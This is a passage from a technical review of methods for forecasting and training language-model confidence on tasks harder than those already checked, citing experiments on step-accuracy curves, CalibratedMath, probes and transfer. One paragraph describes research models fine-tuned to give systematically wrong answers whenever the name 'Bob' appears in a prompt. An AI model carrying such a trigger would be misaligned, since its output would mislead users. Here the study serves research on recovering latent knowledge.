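Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) give an example of moving the cutoff in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, although they forecast the benchmark scores of later models rather than calibration. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. On the leading models, the six methods had typical errors of 8 to 20 percentage points. Forecasts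 from successive cutoffs share much of their data, so success at three cutoffs on one task is weaker evidence than success on three different tasks.

### Accuracy when every step must succeed

The simplest accuracy curve assumes that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability *p* whatever happened before, and that a single mistake spoils the answer. Two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* succeed with probability

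accuracy = *p*ⁿ.

To find the length at which accuracy falls to some value *s*, set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With *s* = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right falls to 50% accuracy at 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right falls to 50% at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets it handle tasks about ten times as long.

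Doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy, so a model with 45% accuracy at 40 steps should have about 20% at 80. If the experimenter marked 400 questions at 40 steps, the 45% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the forecast for 80 steps runs from 16% to 25%.

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from a property an experimenter can test below the cutoff. If a model gets 80% of one type of question right and 70% of another, it should get both right 56% of the time when a prompt combines one of each. A different result on pairs of short problems would be an early warning against using *p*ⁿ.

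The formula suits long calculations better than problems that depend on an insight. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to mathematical programming problems, replacing the number of steps with the time people need to solve them. But the study treats the formula as a starting point, because solving many of these problems depends more on finding one correct simplification than on completing a long derivation without errors.

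### Why real models depart from the formula

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Models were given a dictionary that paired 100 common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the seven models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

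To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when every earlier total was correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong totals, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong.

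Self-conditioning doesn't necessarily make *p*ⁿ too optimistic, because if one mistake fails the whole task, further mistakes can't lower the score. The main danger is in estimating *p*. An average over all steps includes those that follow a mistake, so it understates how often a model gets a step right when all earlier steps are right. The loss of accuracy that occurs even when all earlier steps are right does make long error-free runs rarer than a constant *p* would imply.

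Models can also correct their mistakes, though not reliably, and this would raise accuracy above *p*ⁿ when only the final answer counts. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first. The extra text then filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

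Accuracy can fall more slowly than *p*ⁿ if some questions at a level are easier than others. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half the questions and 95% on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 75% at 10 steps, and extrapolating from that with a single *p* predicts 10% at 80 steps. Its actual accuracy at 80 steps is 23%, because it still solves 45% of the easier half.

*CodeWalk* (2026) reports an even slower decline. Models had to work out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, and each program was built by chaining stages together. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten. If each stage had carried the same independent risk of failure, accuracy with ten stages would have been about 2%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from something other than the number of stages.

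### Two curves that fit the same results

Even when accuracy follows *p*ⁿ exactly, a forecast of the gap between confidence and accuracy can be badly wrong. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right and the experimenter has checked its answers at 10, 20 and 40 steps. Two simple curves fit the model's confidence at those lengths.

One is a straight line in the logarithm of length, where each doubling lowers confidence by 11.5 points:

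confidence = 0.855 − 0.115 × log₂(*n*/10).

The other is a straight line in accuracy:

confidence = 0.343 + 0.617 × accuracy.

| Steps | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Line in log length | Line in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0.20 | Hidden | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 160 | 0.04 | Hidden | 0.40 | 0.37 |
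| 320 | 0.002 | Hidden | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 1,280 | Nearly 0 | Hidden | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Both lines come within about 0.01 of every checked result, and their forecasts remain close to each other up to 160 steps. At 1,280 steps, however, the line in log length forecasts 5% confidence, while the line in accuracy forecasts 34%. Accuracy there is nearly zero, so these are also the forecast gaps between confidence and accuracy. The first forecast implies that the model will be almost calibrated on very long problems, and the second that it will remain badly overconfident.

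The checked data can't show which line is right. The line in accuracy fits half a point better, but that difference could easily be noise. The line in log length gives negative confidence beyond about 1,730 steps, so it must fail by then, but it could still hold at 1,280.

Adding the baselines shows how little a success at 80 steps would prove.

| Forecast | Gap at 80 steps | Gap at 1,280 steps |
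|---|---|---|
| Gap unchanged | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Confidence unchanged | +0.42 | +0.62 |
| Line in log length | +0.31 | +0.05 |
| Line in accuracy | +0.27 | +0.34 |

Suppose the experimenter reveals the results at 80 steps and finds a gap of +0.30. Both fitted curves come within 3 points of that gap, while both baselines miss by 12 or 13. This is clearly a reason to put some trust in the curves at twice the length of the longest checked problem, but their predictions still differ by 29 points at 1,280 steps.

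Measuring confidence doesn't require an answer key, so the experimenter can easily choose between the lines by giving the model some 1,280-step problems and asking how confident it is. Forecasting confidence is necessary only when the harder questions aren't available yet or are too expensive to run. Otherwise, it's better to measure confidence directly and forecast only accuracy. In a hide-and-reveal test, the experimenter can both forecast and measure confidence to see how much of the error comes from each curve.

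Accuracy has no such shortcut and is subject to the same ambiguity. The research organisation METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. If accuracy followed *p*ⁿ, they would be about three times shorter. Ord (2025) nevertheless argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve.

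Ord abandoned that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. But the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, and their predictions differed for very short and very long tasks. The Weibull estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time was one-twentieth of the estimate from METR's curve.

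*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that such a curve can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even a rising failure rate, can produce the same curve. Attempting each task more than once helps to separate these cases. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task is a coin flip, but 50% of the time if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others.

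Using repeated attempts in METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of falling failure rates. For five leading models in one release of the data, the evidence was against falling failure rates, though this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. A clearer answer would require observing the same task at several lengths, which is possible with the Tower of Hanoi questions that ask for only the first *c* moves.

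### What breaks a forecast

The most serious problem is a sudden collapse in accuracy just beyond the cutoff. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on repetitive tasks such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They measured 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task, and all of them fell more sharply than *p*ⁿ. Accuracy dropped to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344, far too short for the context window to be the cause. They described the curves with the formula

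accuracy = exp(−*bn* × *α*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *b* sets the initial error rate and *α* controls how quickly errors become more common as the task gets longer. If *α* is 1, the formula reduces to *p*ⁿ.

In an invented example with *b* = 0.00098 and an *α* of 1.02, which is within the reported range, accuracy is 97% at 20 steps, 92% at 40, 50% at 100 and 6% at 150. A *p*ⁿ curve through the result at 40 steps predicts 81% at 100 steps and 73% at 150. If the model's confidence at 150 steps is 80%, the predicted gap between confidence and accuracy is 7 points, but the actual gap is 74.

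A warning sign at the checked levels is that −ln(accuracy)/*n* rises by about half between 20 and 40 steps, whereas it would be the same at every length if errors were independent. An experimenter could easily mistake this rise for noise with 400 questions at each level, but it would be clear with 4,000.

Even a clear warning wouldn't show exactly where the collapse will come. Hou and colleagues compared their formula with three other curves with two adjustable parameters and couldn't tell from the data which was right. All four agreed to within 15% on the length at which accuracy falls to 50%, but they had been fitted to results from both sides of the drop, whereas a forecaster has results only from before it.

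The difficulty of a step can also depend on the size of the whole problem. In the puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on a Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, but went wrong before move 50 on one with 12 disks. An estimate of per-move accuracy based on the smaller puzzle would have been far too high for the larger one.

Forecasts can also fail because a model changes its strategy. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply long strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. Its accuracy fell to 50% at a length of about 80 when it worked on the whole string, 136 when it split the string in two, and 155 when it split it in three. If a model starts splitting problems by itself just above the cutoff, a forecast from shorter problems will be too pessimistic. But splitting doesn't always help, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes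 when recombining the parts. An experimenter can look for such changes without marking the answers, by reading some of the model's working above the cutoff.

Limits on time or text can make performance collapse abruptly, for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of each step. In *CodeWalk*, the small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% accuracy with one stage to 3.8% with two, almost entirely because it ran out of time. In one of the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B stopped giving valid answers once its context window was full. These failures are easier to foresee than a loss of accuracy because the experimenter can plot response length against difficulty and see where responses will reach the limit.

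A forecast for one version of a model may be useless for the next. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could look up and add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. An experimenter should record the exact version and reasoning settings, and repeat some of the checked levels whenever either changes.

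Corrections to confidence may also need refitting. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted curves that adjust a model's confidence on mathematics questions, then applied them to other datasets and models with uneven results. Transfer between two of them could work better in one direction than in the other. Refitting may not need much data, though, since 50 marked answers were enough for a substantial improvement. Some of the easier datasets needed more for the improvement to be stable.

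### How far past the cutoff anyone has tested

No published study appears to have run this full procedure on calibration, so nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work at any distance beyond the checked levels. Existing studies each cover only part of the test. Michael and colleagues measured the gap at four levels of difficulty but did not hide the harder levels and forecast them. Hou and colleagues left out one length at a time and predicted its accuracy from the others, but most of the omitted lengths fell between lengths that were checked. They also didn't measure confidence. Pimpale and colleagues forecast beyond their data, but they predicted the scores of newer models.

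Anyone who runs the procedure should report the tested distance as a multiple of the cutoff, the length of the longest checked problem. For example, if forecasts from a cutoff of 40 steps hold up at 160 steps, the distance is four times the cutoff. If forecasts from cutoffs of 80 and 160 also hold up at four times their length, there is some basis for using results up to 320 steps to forecast the gap at 1,280 steps, but a forecast for 10,000 steps would still be a guess.

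The range of accuracy that the test covered is also worth reporting. A forecast that holds while accuracy falls from 95% to 85% hasn't been tested where the gap between confidence and accuracy can change fastest, even if the problems became ten times longer. Forecasting becomes easier again once accuracy is close to zero, because only confidence is left to forecast.

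## Training confidence on easy tasks and testing it on hard ones

Forecasting leaves a model's confidence unchanged, but researchers can also try to improve it by training the model, or a probe that reads its activations, on checked answers. Most of these answers are to easy questions, so the training has to carry over to questions harder than any it included.

### The CalibratedMath experiment

Lin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022 with CalibratedMath, their set of 21 arithmetic tasks. The tasks fall into three groups. Add-subtract covers addition, subtraction and similar tasks such as rounding. Multiply-divide covers multiplication, division, remainders and percentages. Multi-answer covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100".

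The researchers trained GPT-3 on Add-subtract, whose tasks split into 109 sub-tasks that differ in number of digits and number format. GPT-3 first answered 100 questions from each sub-task. The researchers labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on its sub-task, so if 59 of the 100 were right, all 100 got the label 59%. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on these roughly 10,000 examples to write such a percentage after an answer. The answers stayed fixed, so the training could change only the confidence.

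These labels contain no information about individual questions, so 4,000 + 3,000 has the same label as 4,387 + 3,965 even though it is much easier. The researchers stopped training after about 2,700 examples, because GPT-3's percentages were still getting closer to the labels but were no longer getting better at predicting whether a particular answer was right.

They then tested the confidence on the other two groups. The table gives Brier scores and ECE, both multiplied by 100. The constant guess is the single probability that scored best on the training set.

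| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| One of five stated labels, after training | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
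| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Formula using digits, operation and format | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

### The clear success was on easier questions

On Multi-answer, the stated percentages scored 22.0, much better than the constant guess's 34.1. But these questions were easier for GPT-3 than the ones it had trained on. Its median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65% on Multi-answer and 21% on Add-subtract. The experiment therefore showed that GPT-3's confidence could rise when questions got easier, although it remained underconfident.

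On multiply-divide, the harder set, the stated percentages did no better than the constant guess. Their Brier score was 15.5, compared with 15.3 for the constant guess, and their ECE was more than twice as high.

Multiply-divide was also only a little harder than the training questions. A constant guess's scores depend only on its confidence and the accuracy, so they imply a constant of about 26%, with mean accuracy of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. The step to easier questions was therefore about 31 percentage points, and the step to harder ones less than 9. A constant guess will do well when accuracy changes so little.

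GPT-3's stated percentages on Multiply-divide separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but their general level was off. An ECE of 19.0 accounts for at least 3.6 points of the Brier score (0.19² = 0.036), which leaves at most about 12. That is lower than the 14.6 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score. At least some of the miscalibration was overconfidence, since a model with 18% accuracy can't be underconfident by 19 points on average.

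Lin and colleagues also trained a version that stated one of five labels instead of a percentage, each covering a 20-point range. The labels were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked slightly better than words such as "low" and "high". This version did beat the constant's Brier score on the harder set, 12.7 to 15.3, but not its ECE. The paper's comparison with simple heuristics gives 29.0 and 12.7 for stated confidence, instead of the 22.0 and 15.5 it gives elsewhere, because it uses the five-label version's scores.

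The probability of the answer's tokens, which needed no training, gave the best Brier score on the harder set. It did worst on Multi-answer, where many correct answers split the probability and each one gets a low value. Part of the advantage of stated confidence on Multi-answer may therefore come from the form of the questions rather than their difficulty.

### Whether GPT-3 learned more than digit counts

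To check whether GPT-3 had merely learned to state lower confidence for longer numbers, the researchers fitted a formula to the training set using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The formula's Brier scores were worse than those of both versions of stated confidence on both test sets, but sometimes only slightly (29.7 against 29.0 for the five labels on Multi-answer). Its ECE on Multiply-divide was slightly better than that of the stated percentages (18.5 against 19.0). The formula was also at a disadvantage because the training set, Add-subtract, contains no information about how much harder multiplication is, which GPT-3 could have learned from its original training.

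When the researchers put 50 labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, its confidence on new questions was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples can't cover all 109 sub-tasks, so GPT-3 probably learned from them how to express a judgement of difficulty it could already make, rather than how to judge difficulty.

When the researchers swapped the sets and trained on Multiply-divide, the stated percentages had an ECE of 40.7 on Multi-answer, slightly worse than the constant's 39.5. Few sub-tasks in Multiply-divide have accuracy above 50%, but most of those in Multi-answer do. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 would state a percentage only if that exact figure had appeared in training. A model trained only on levels where it gets over 90% right would instead have seen almost no low percentages, and might not produce them when it needed to.

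An experimenter can reduce this problem by mixing tasks in the training set. For example, to test calibration on long multiplication, they could train the model on short multiplication, which it gets right, and on a different task that it mostly gets wrong. The model would then practise stating low confidence without seeing any marked answers to long multiplication.

### Corrections and rewards

An experimenter can correct a model's confidence with a fitted curve instead of changing the model. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports results for a case close to the synthetic test. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, and GSMHard has similar problems with much larger numbers. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of GSM8K right and 35% of GSMHard. When its confidence was measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens, its ECE on GSMHard was 0.62.

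A correction fitted on the easier GSM8K problems reduced the ECE on GSMHard to 0.41, while one fitted on other GSMHard problems reduced it to 0.06. If the model was overconfident throughout, the GSM8K correction lowered its mean confidence on GSMHard from about 97% to 76%, which is near its accuracy on GSM8K but still 41 points above its accuracy on GSMHard. A correction fitted on GSMHard made calibration on GSM8K worse, raising the ECE from 0.17 to 0.36.

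The hard-easy effect can persist even when reinforcement learning directly rewards calibrated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one such method, RLCR, which also rewards correct answers. After training, the model's confidence was 23 points above its accuracy on MinervaMath, a hard set of math problems. On the easier MATH-500 it was underconfident, with an ECE of 7.5%. Supervised training before RLCR roughly halved both errors, to 12.0% and 3.9%. The two sets contain different problems, so something other than difficulty may explain part of the difference.

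### Why a model that is always right teaches a probe nothing

A probe needs examples of the model being wrong. In its simplest form, it computes a confidence

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The usual training penalty is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. If every answer in the training data is right, any increase in *p* lowers the penalty. Raising *b* alone can bring it as close to zero as anyone likes, so the data never show which activations accompany a mistake. The resulting probe gives nearly 100% to everything. On a level where the model gets 30% right, it is overconfident by about 70 points.

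A few errors are of little use for training confidence. A model with 99.5% accuracy makes about five mistakes in 1,000 marked answers, and these may have little in common with its mistakes on hard questions. In synthetic tasks, experimenters can avoid this by raising the difficulty until the model fails more often. But strong models now get nearly everything right on many older collections of natural questions, and new hard questions are expensive to write and check.

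Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, get around the shortage by deliberately weakening the model. They collected 1,000 easy questions, half on science and half on common sense, on which three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters all scored over 90%. They weakened each model with either dropout or unlearning. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network while the model answers. Unlearning runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the model's weights to make its usual answers to easy science questions less likely. They trained a probe on the weakened model's activations, then attached it to the original model, which answered the hard questions.

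They chose the amount of dropout or unlearning that made the probe's confidence vary most across easy questions. This method needs no marked hard questions, so an experimenter could use it in a hide-and-reveal test without looking at the hidden answers.

The hard questions came from GPQA, a set written by science experts, and from the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with many answer options. The table shows Brier scores for probes that read the model's activations after it had answered. The last column shows the score for always stating the model's true accuracy on that test as the confidence, although nobody could know that accuracy in advance.

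| Test | Model | Accuracy | Ordinary probe | Probe from unlearning | Probe from dropout | Constant at true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.186 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.247 |
| GPQA | Gemma 3 12B | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.232 |
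| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.249 |

The ordinary probes failed much as the argument about always-right data predicts, although their training data did include some mistakes. The worst ECE was 0.73, for a probe that read Llama's activations before Llama answered GPQA questions. That implies a mean confidence of about 97%, when Llama got only a quarter of the questions right. Dropout cut this ECE to 0.28. Across 12 comparisons, covering probes that read activations before the answer and probes that read them after, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning improved it in 10.

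These gains are large mainly because the ordinary probes were bad. A probe that always gave 50% would score 0.25. Only one of the 12 probes trained on weakened models beat that on GPQA, and five of 12 did on MMLU-Pro. The improvement also came almost entirely from lowering confidence in general. Dropout reduced AUROC as often as it raised it, and unlearning reduced it in eight of 12 cases.

Lowering confidence can worsen calibration on easy questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, Phi-4 was 98% accurate. With dropout, the ECE of the probe that read its activations before the answer rose from 0.07 to 0.27, so the probe's mean confidence was only about 71%. With unlearning, the ECE was 0.01. A constant 50% would still do far worse on these questions. Its Brier score would again be 0.25, compared with 0.12 or less for every probe from a weakened model. The method therefore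 reduces overconfidence on hard questions while keeping confidence reasonable on easy ones, which a constant can't do.

Hager and colleagues also tried to create uncertainty with ambiguous or unanswerable questions, but probes trained this way did not become better calibrated on hard questions. This fits the distinction between irreducible uncertainty and a model's own mistakes, and suggests that training on one prepares probes poorly for the other.

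### Probes that judge harder statements

Other researchers have trained probes on easy items and measured whether the probes could still separate true from false on hard ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied whether a probe could find the truth when neither the model's output nor a human check was reliable. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

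The researchers sorted each dataset by difficulty, which for addition meant the size of the smaller number. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The easy-trained probe thus recovered

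(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 75%

of the difference. Results varied by task, from 88% for multiplication and 81% for addition to 49% for subtraction.

They also tested methods that need no marked answers and so could learn directly from the hard questions. One searches the activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the difference when trained on easy questions, but only 15% when trained on questions of every difficulty.

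More recent work found much poorer transfer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to recognise correct equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52. The probes did well on new equations of this kind, significantly worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on equations with three. Probes trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

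The two studies made questions harder in different ways. For addition, Mallen and colleagues used larger numbers but kept a single operation, while Poulis and colleagues added operations, so the model had to hold intermediate results. A probe may generalize to larger numbers but not to more operations. The models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, may also have been unable to evaluate longer equations without writing anything down, in which case a probe would have had nothing to detect.

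Probes trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the probes trained on two cities missed. With two cities, a model can check both facts without counting, so the easy task may have required a different computation.

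Both studies looked at whether a given statement was true. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked instead at whether the model's own answer was right. They trained probes on a small model's three-digit additions to predict whether the first digit of its answer would be right, and got over 90% accuracy on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The same probes were about 85% accurate on addition steps within GSM8K word problems. This is encouraging evidence that the probes transfer to a new setting, but the additions themselves were hardly any harder.

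Reasoning may weaken probes that read activations before the model starts to answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that such probes got worse at predicting success rates as the reasoning level of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, increased. If getting the answer right depends on a long calculation, the activations before it can contain only part of the information needed to predict success.

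The usual test sets may also make these methods look better than they are. According to Canavan and colleagues, these sets often have balanced training data, only questions with a well-defined answer, and no feature more prominent than truth. Real collections of checked questions may have none of these advantages. In particular, most of a strong model's checked answers will be right, so the data will be unbalanced.

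### Good discrimination with the wrong level of confidence

Even perfect transfer in these probe studies would leave calibration unsettled, because AUROC ignores the general level of confidence. If *a* is the model's accuracy on a set of questions, the odds that an answer is right, given some reading from a probe, are

odds = *L* × *a* / (1 − *a*),

where *L* is how many times more common that reading is among right answers than among wrong ones.

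A reading with *L* = 11 is 11 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. On an easy level with 90% accuracy, the odds that the answer is right are 11 × 9 = 99 to 1, so the correct confidence is 99%. On a hard level with 30% accuracy, the odds are 11 × 3/7, or about 4.7 to 1, so it is 82%. For a reading that is equally common among right and wrong answers (*L* = 1), the correct confidence drops from 90% on the easy level to 30% on the hard one. The probe can therefore separate right from wrong answers equally well at both levels, with the same AUROC, and still be badly overconfident on the hard one.

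This also suggests a way to combine training with forecasting. An experimenter can forecast accuracy at a hidden level, substitute the forecast for *a*, and adjust every confidence accordingly. The adjustment assumes that *L* stays the same as questions get harder, which the results with longer equations give some reason to doubt. With synthetic tasks, the experimenter can easily test this assumption by comparing *L* at several levels below the cutoff.

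### Accuracy that generalises does not settle calibration

A larger body of research asks whether training on easy questions makes models more accurate on hard ones. The studies disagree, partly because they measure difficulty differently. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, based their measure on the results of thousands of models on six public tests. They assumed that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β with probability

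1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty, and found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. They then divided each test into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the rest.

Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference grew. Some models ended up less accurate on distant groups than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the range onward. This seems to conflict with earlier findings that easy training data work nearly as well as hard data. Kordi and colleagues point out that many earlier studies relied on human judgements of difficulty, which matched their own measure poorly. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, correlated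 with that measure at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. If a "hard" set contains many questions that are easy for models, training on easy questions will seem to transfer further than it does.

A model's accuracy on hard questions does not determine whether its confidence is calibrated. A model that stays bad at hard questions can still be calibrated if it lowers its confidence to match. If training on easy questions raises a model's accuracy on hard ones from 20% to 60%, but its confidence on the hard ones is 90%, it is still overconfident by 30 points.

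However, predicting whether an answer is right is itself a skill, so the results on accuracy give some reason to expect that it will also weaken as test questions get harder than the training questions. In one way it should transfer more easily than the ability to solve problems, because a model can often recognise that a problem is too hard without solving it. In another way it should transfer less easily, because the correct confidence is mostly high on easy questions and mostly low on hard ones. A model that keeps giving the confidence levels that worked in training will therefore be overconfident on hard questions.

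Training can lower accuracy on distant levels, so if the same training changes both answers and confidence, a growing gap between confidence and accuracy could come from either. Lin and colleagues avoided this by fixing the model's answers before training its confidence. Their experiment did not include a large step to harder questions within one task, but an experimenter could add one by training on two- to six-digit multiplication and testing on seven digits and up. The comparison should include the model's untrained confidence and a constant guess, since both were hard to beat on Multiply-divide, and a formula based on the number of digits. The formula would be a stronger baseline here than in CalibratedMath because the operation stays the same.

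## Testing transfer from synthetic tasks to natural questions with known answers

Training on short multiplication and testing on long multiplication keeps the subject the same. Researchers can also test whether calibration transfers from multiplication to biology, using natural questions whose answers they know but hide until the end.

### How to run the test

The procedure resembles the hide-and-reveal test, with natural questions in place of the upper levels:

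1. Measure the model's confidence and accuracy on several synthetic tasks, at levels where its accuracy ranges from nearly 100% to nearly zero. If the test includes training, train on these tasks alone.
2. Fix the model version, the wording that asks for confidence and any correction curve.
3. Choose sets of natural questions on several subjects, and write down a predicted calibration gap for each.
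4. Run the model on the natural questions, then mark its answers and score the predictions.

A test that includes training needs two comparisons. The first is with the model's confidence before training. The second is with the same method trained on marked questions from the natural set, which shows how much calibration was achievable. Suppose confidence trained on puzzles has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 on biology questions. If training on biology questions gives 0.14, the transfer lost almost nothing, but if it gives 0.03, most of the error comes from the change of task.

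The experimenter should also separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of changing the difficulty. If the model gets 55% of the biology questions right, the fairest comparison is with synthetic puzzles at a difficulty level where it also gets about 55% right. If its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 5 points on the puzzles and 25 points on the biology questions, that would suggest the change of subject added about 20 points. The natural questions should be new where possible, because a model may have memorised the answers to old ones.

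A transfer test can support two claims. The first is that a method transfers, so that confidence trained or corrected on puzzles is also calibrated on biology questions. The second is that puzzle results predict which models will be better calibrated on biology questions, or how quickly a model's confidence will fall as questions get harder.

The ranking of models by calibration can carry over from synthetic tasks to natural questions even if good calibration does not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose five models are overconfident by 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 points on puzzles, and by 22, 25, 29, 34 and 40 points on biology. The ranking is the same on both subjects, but even the best model is overconfident by 22 points on biology. Now suppose a training method brings all five models within 2 points of zero overconfidence on both subjects. Good calibration has carried over, but the remaining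 differences between models are mostly noise, so the two rankings may be unrelated.

### From trivia to arithmetic and code

An early experiment ran in the opposite direction, from natural questions to synthetic ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a trivia question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right to train the prediction. They tested the predictions on other tasks, then repeated the experiment, this time training on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA (which asks for the last word of a passage) and writing Python functions. They did not train either version on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

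| Test questions | Written by a program? | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | No | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | No | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | No | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
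| GSM8K | No | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

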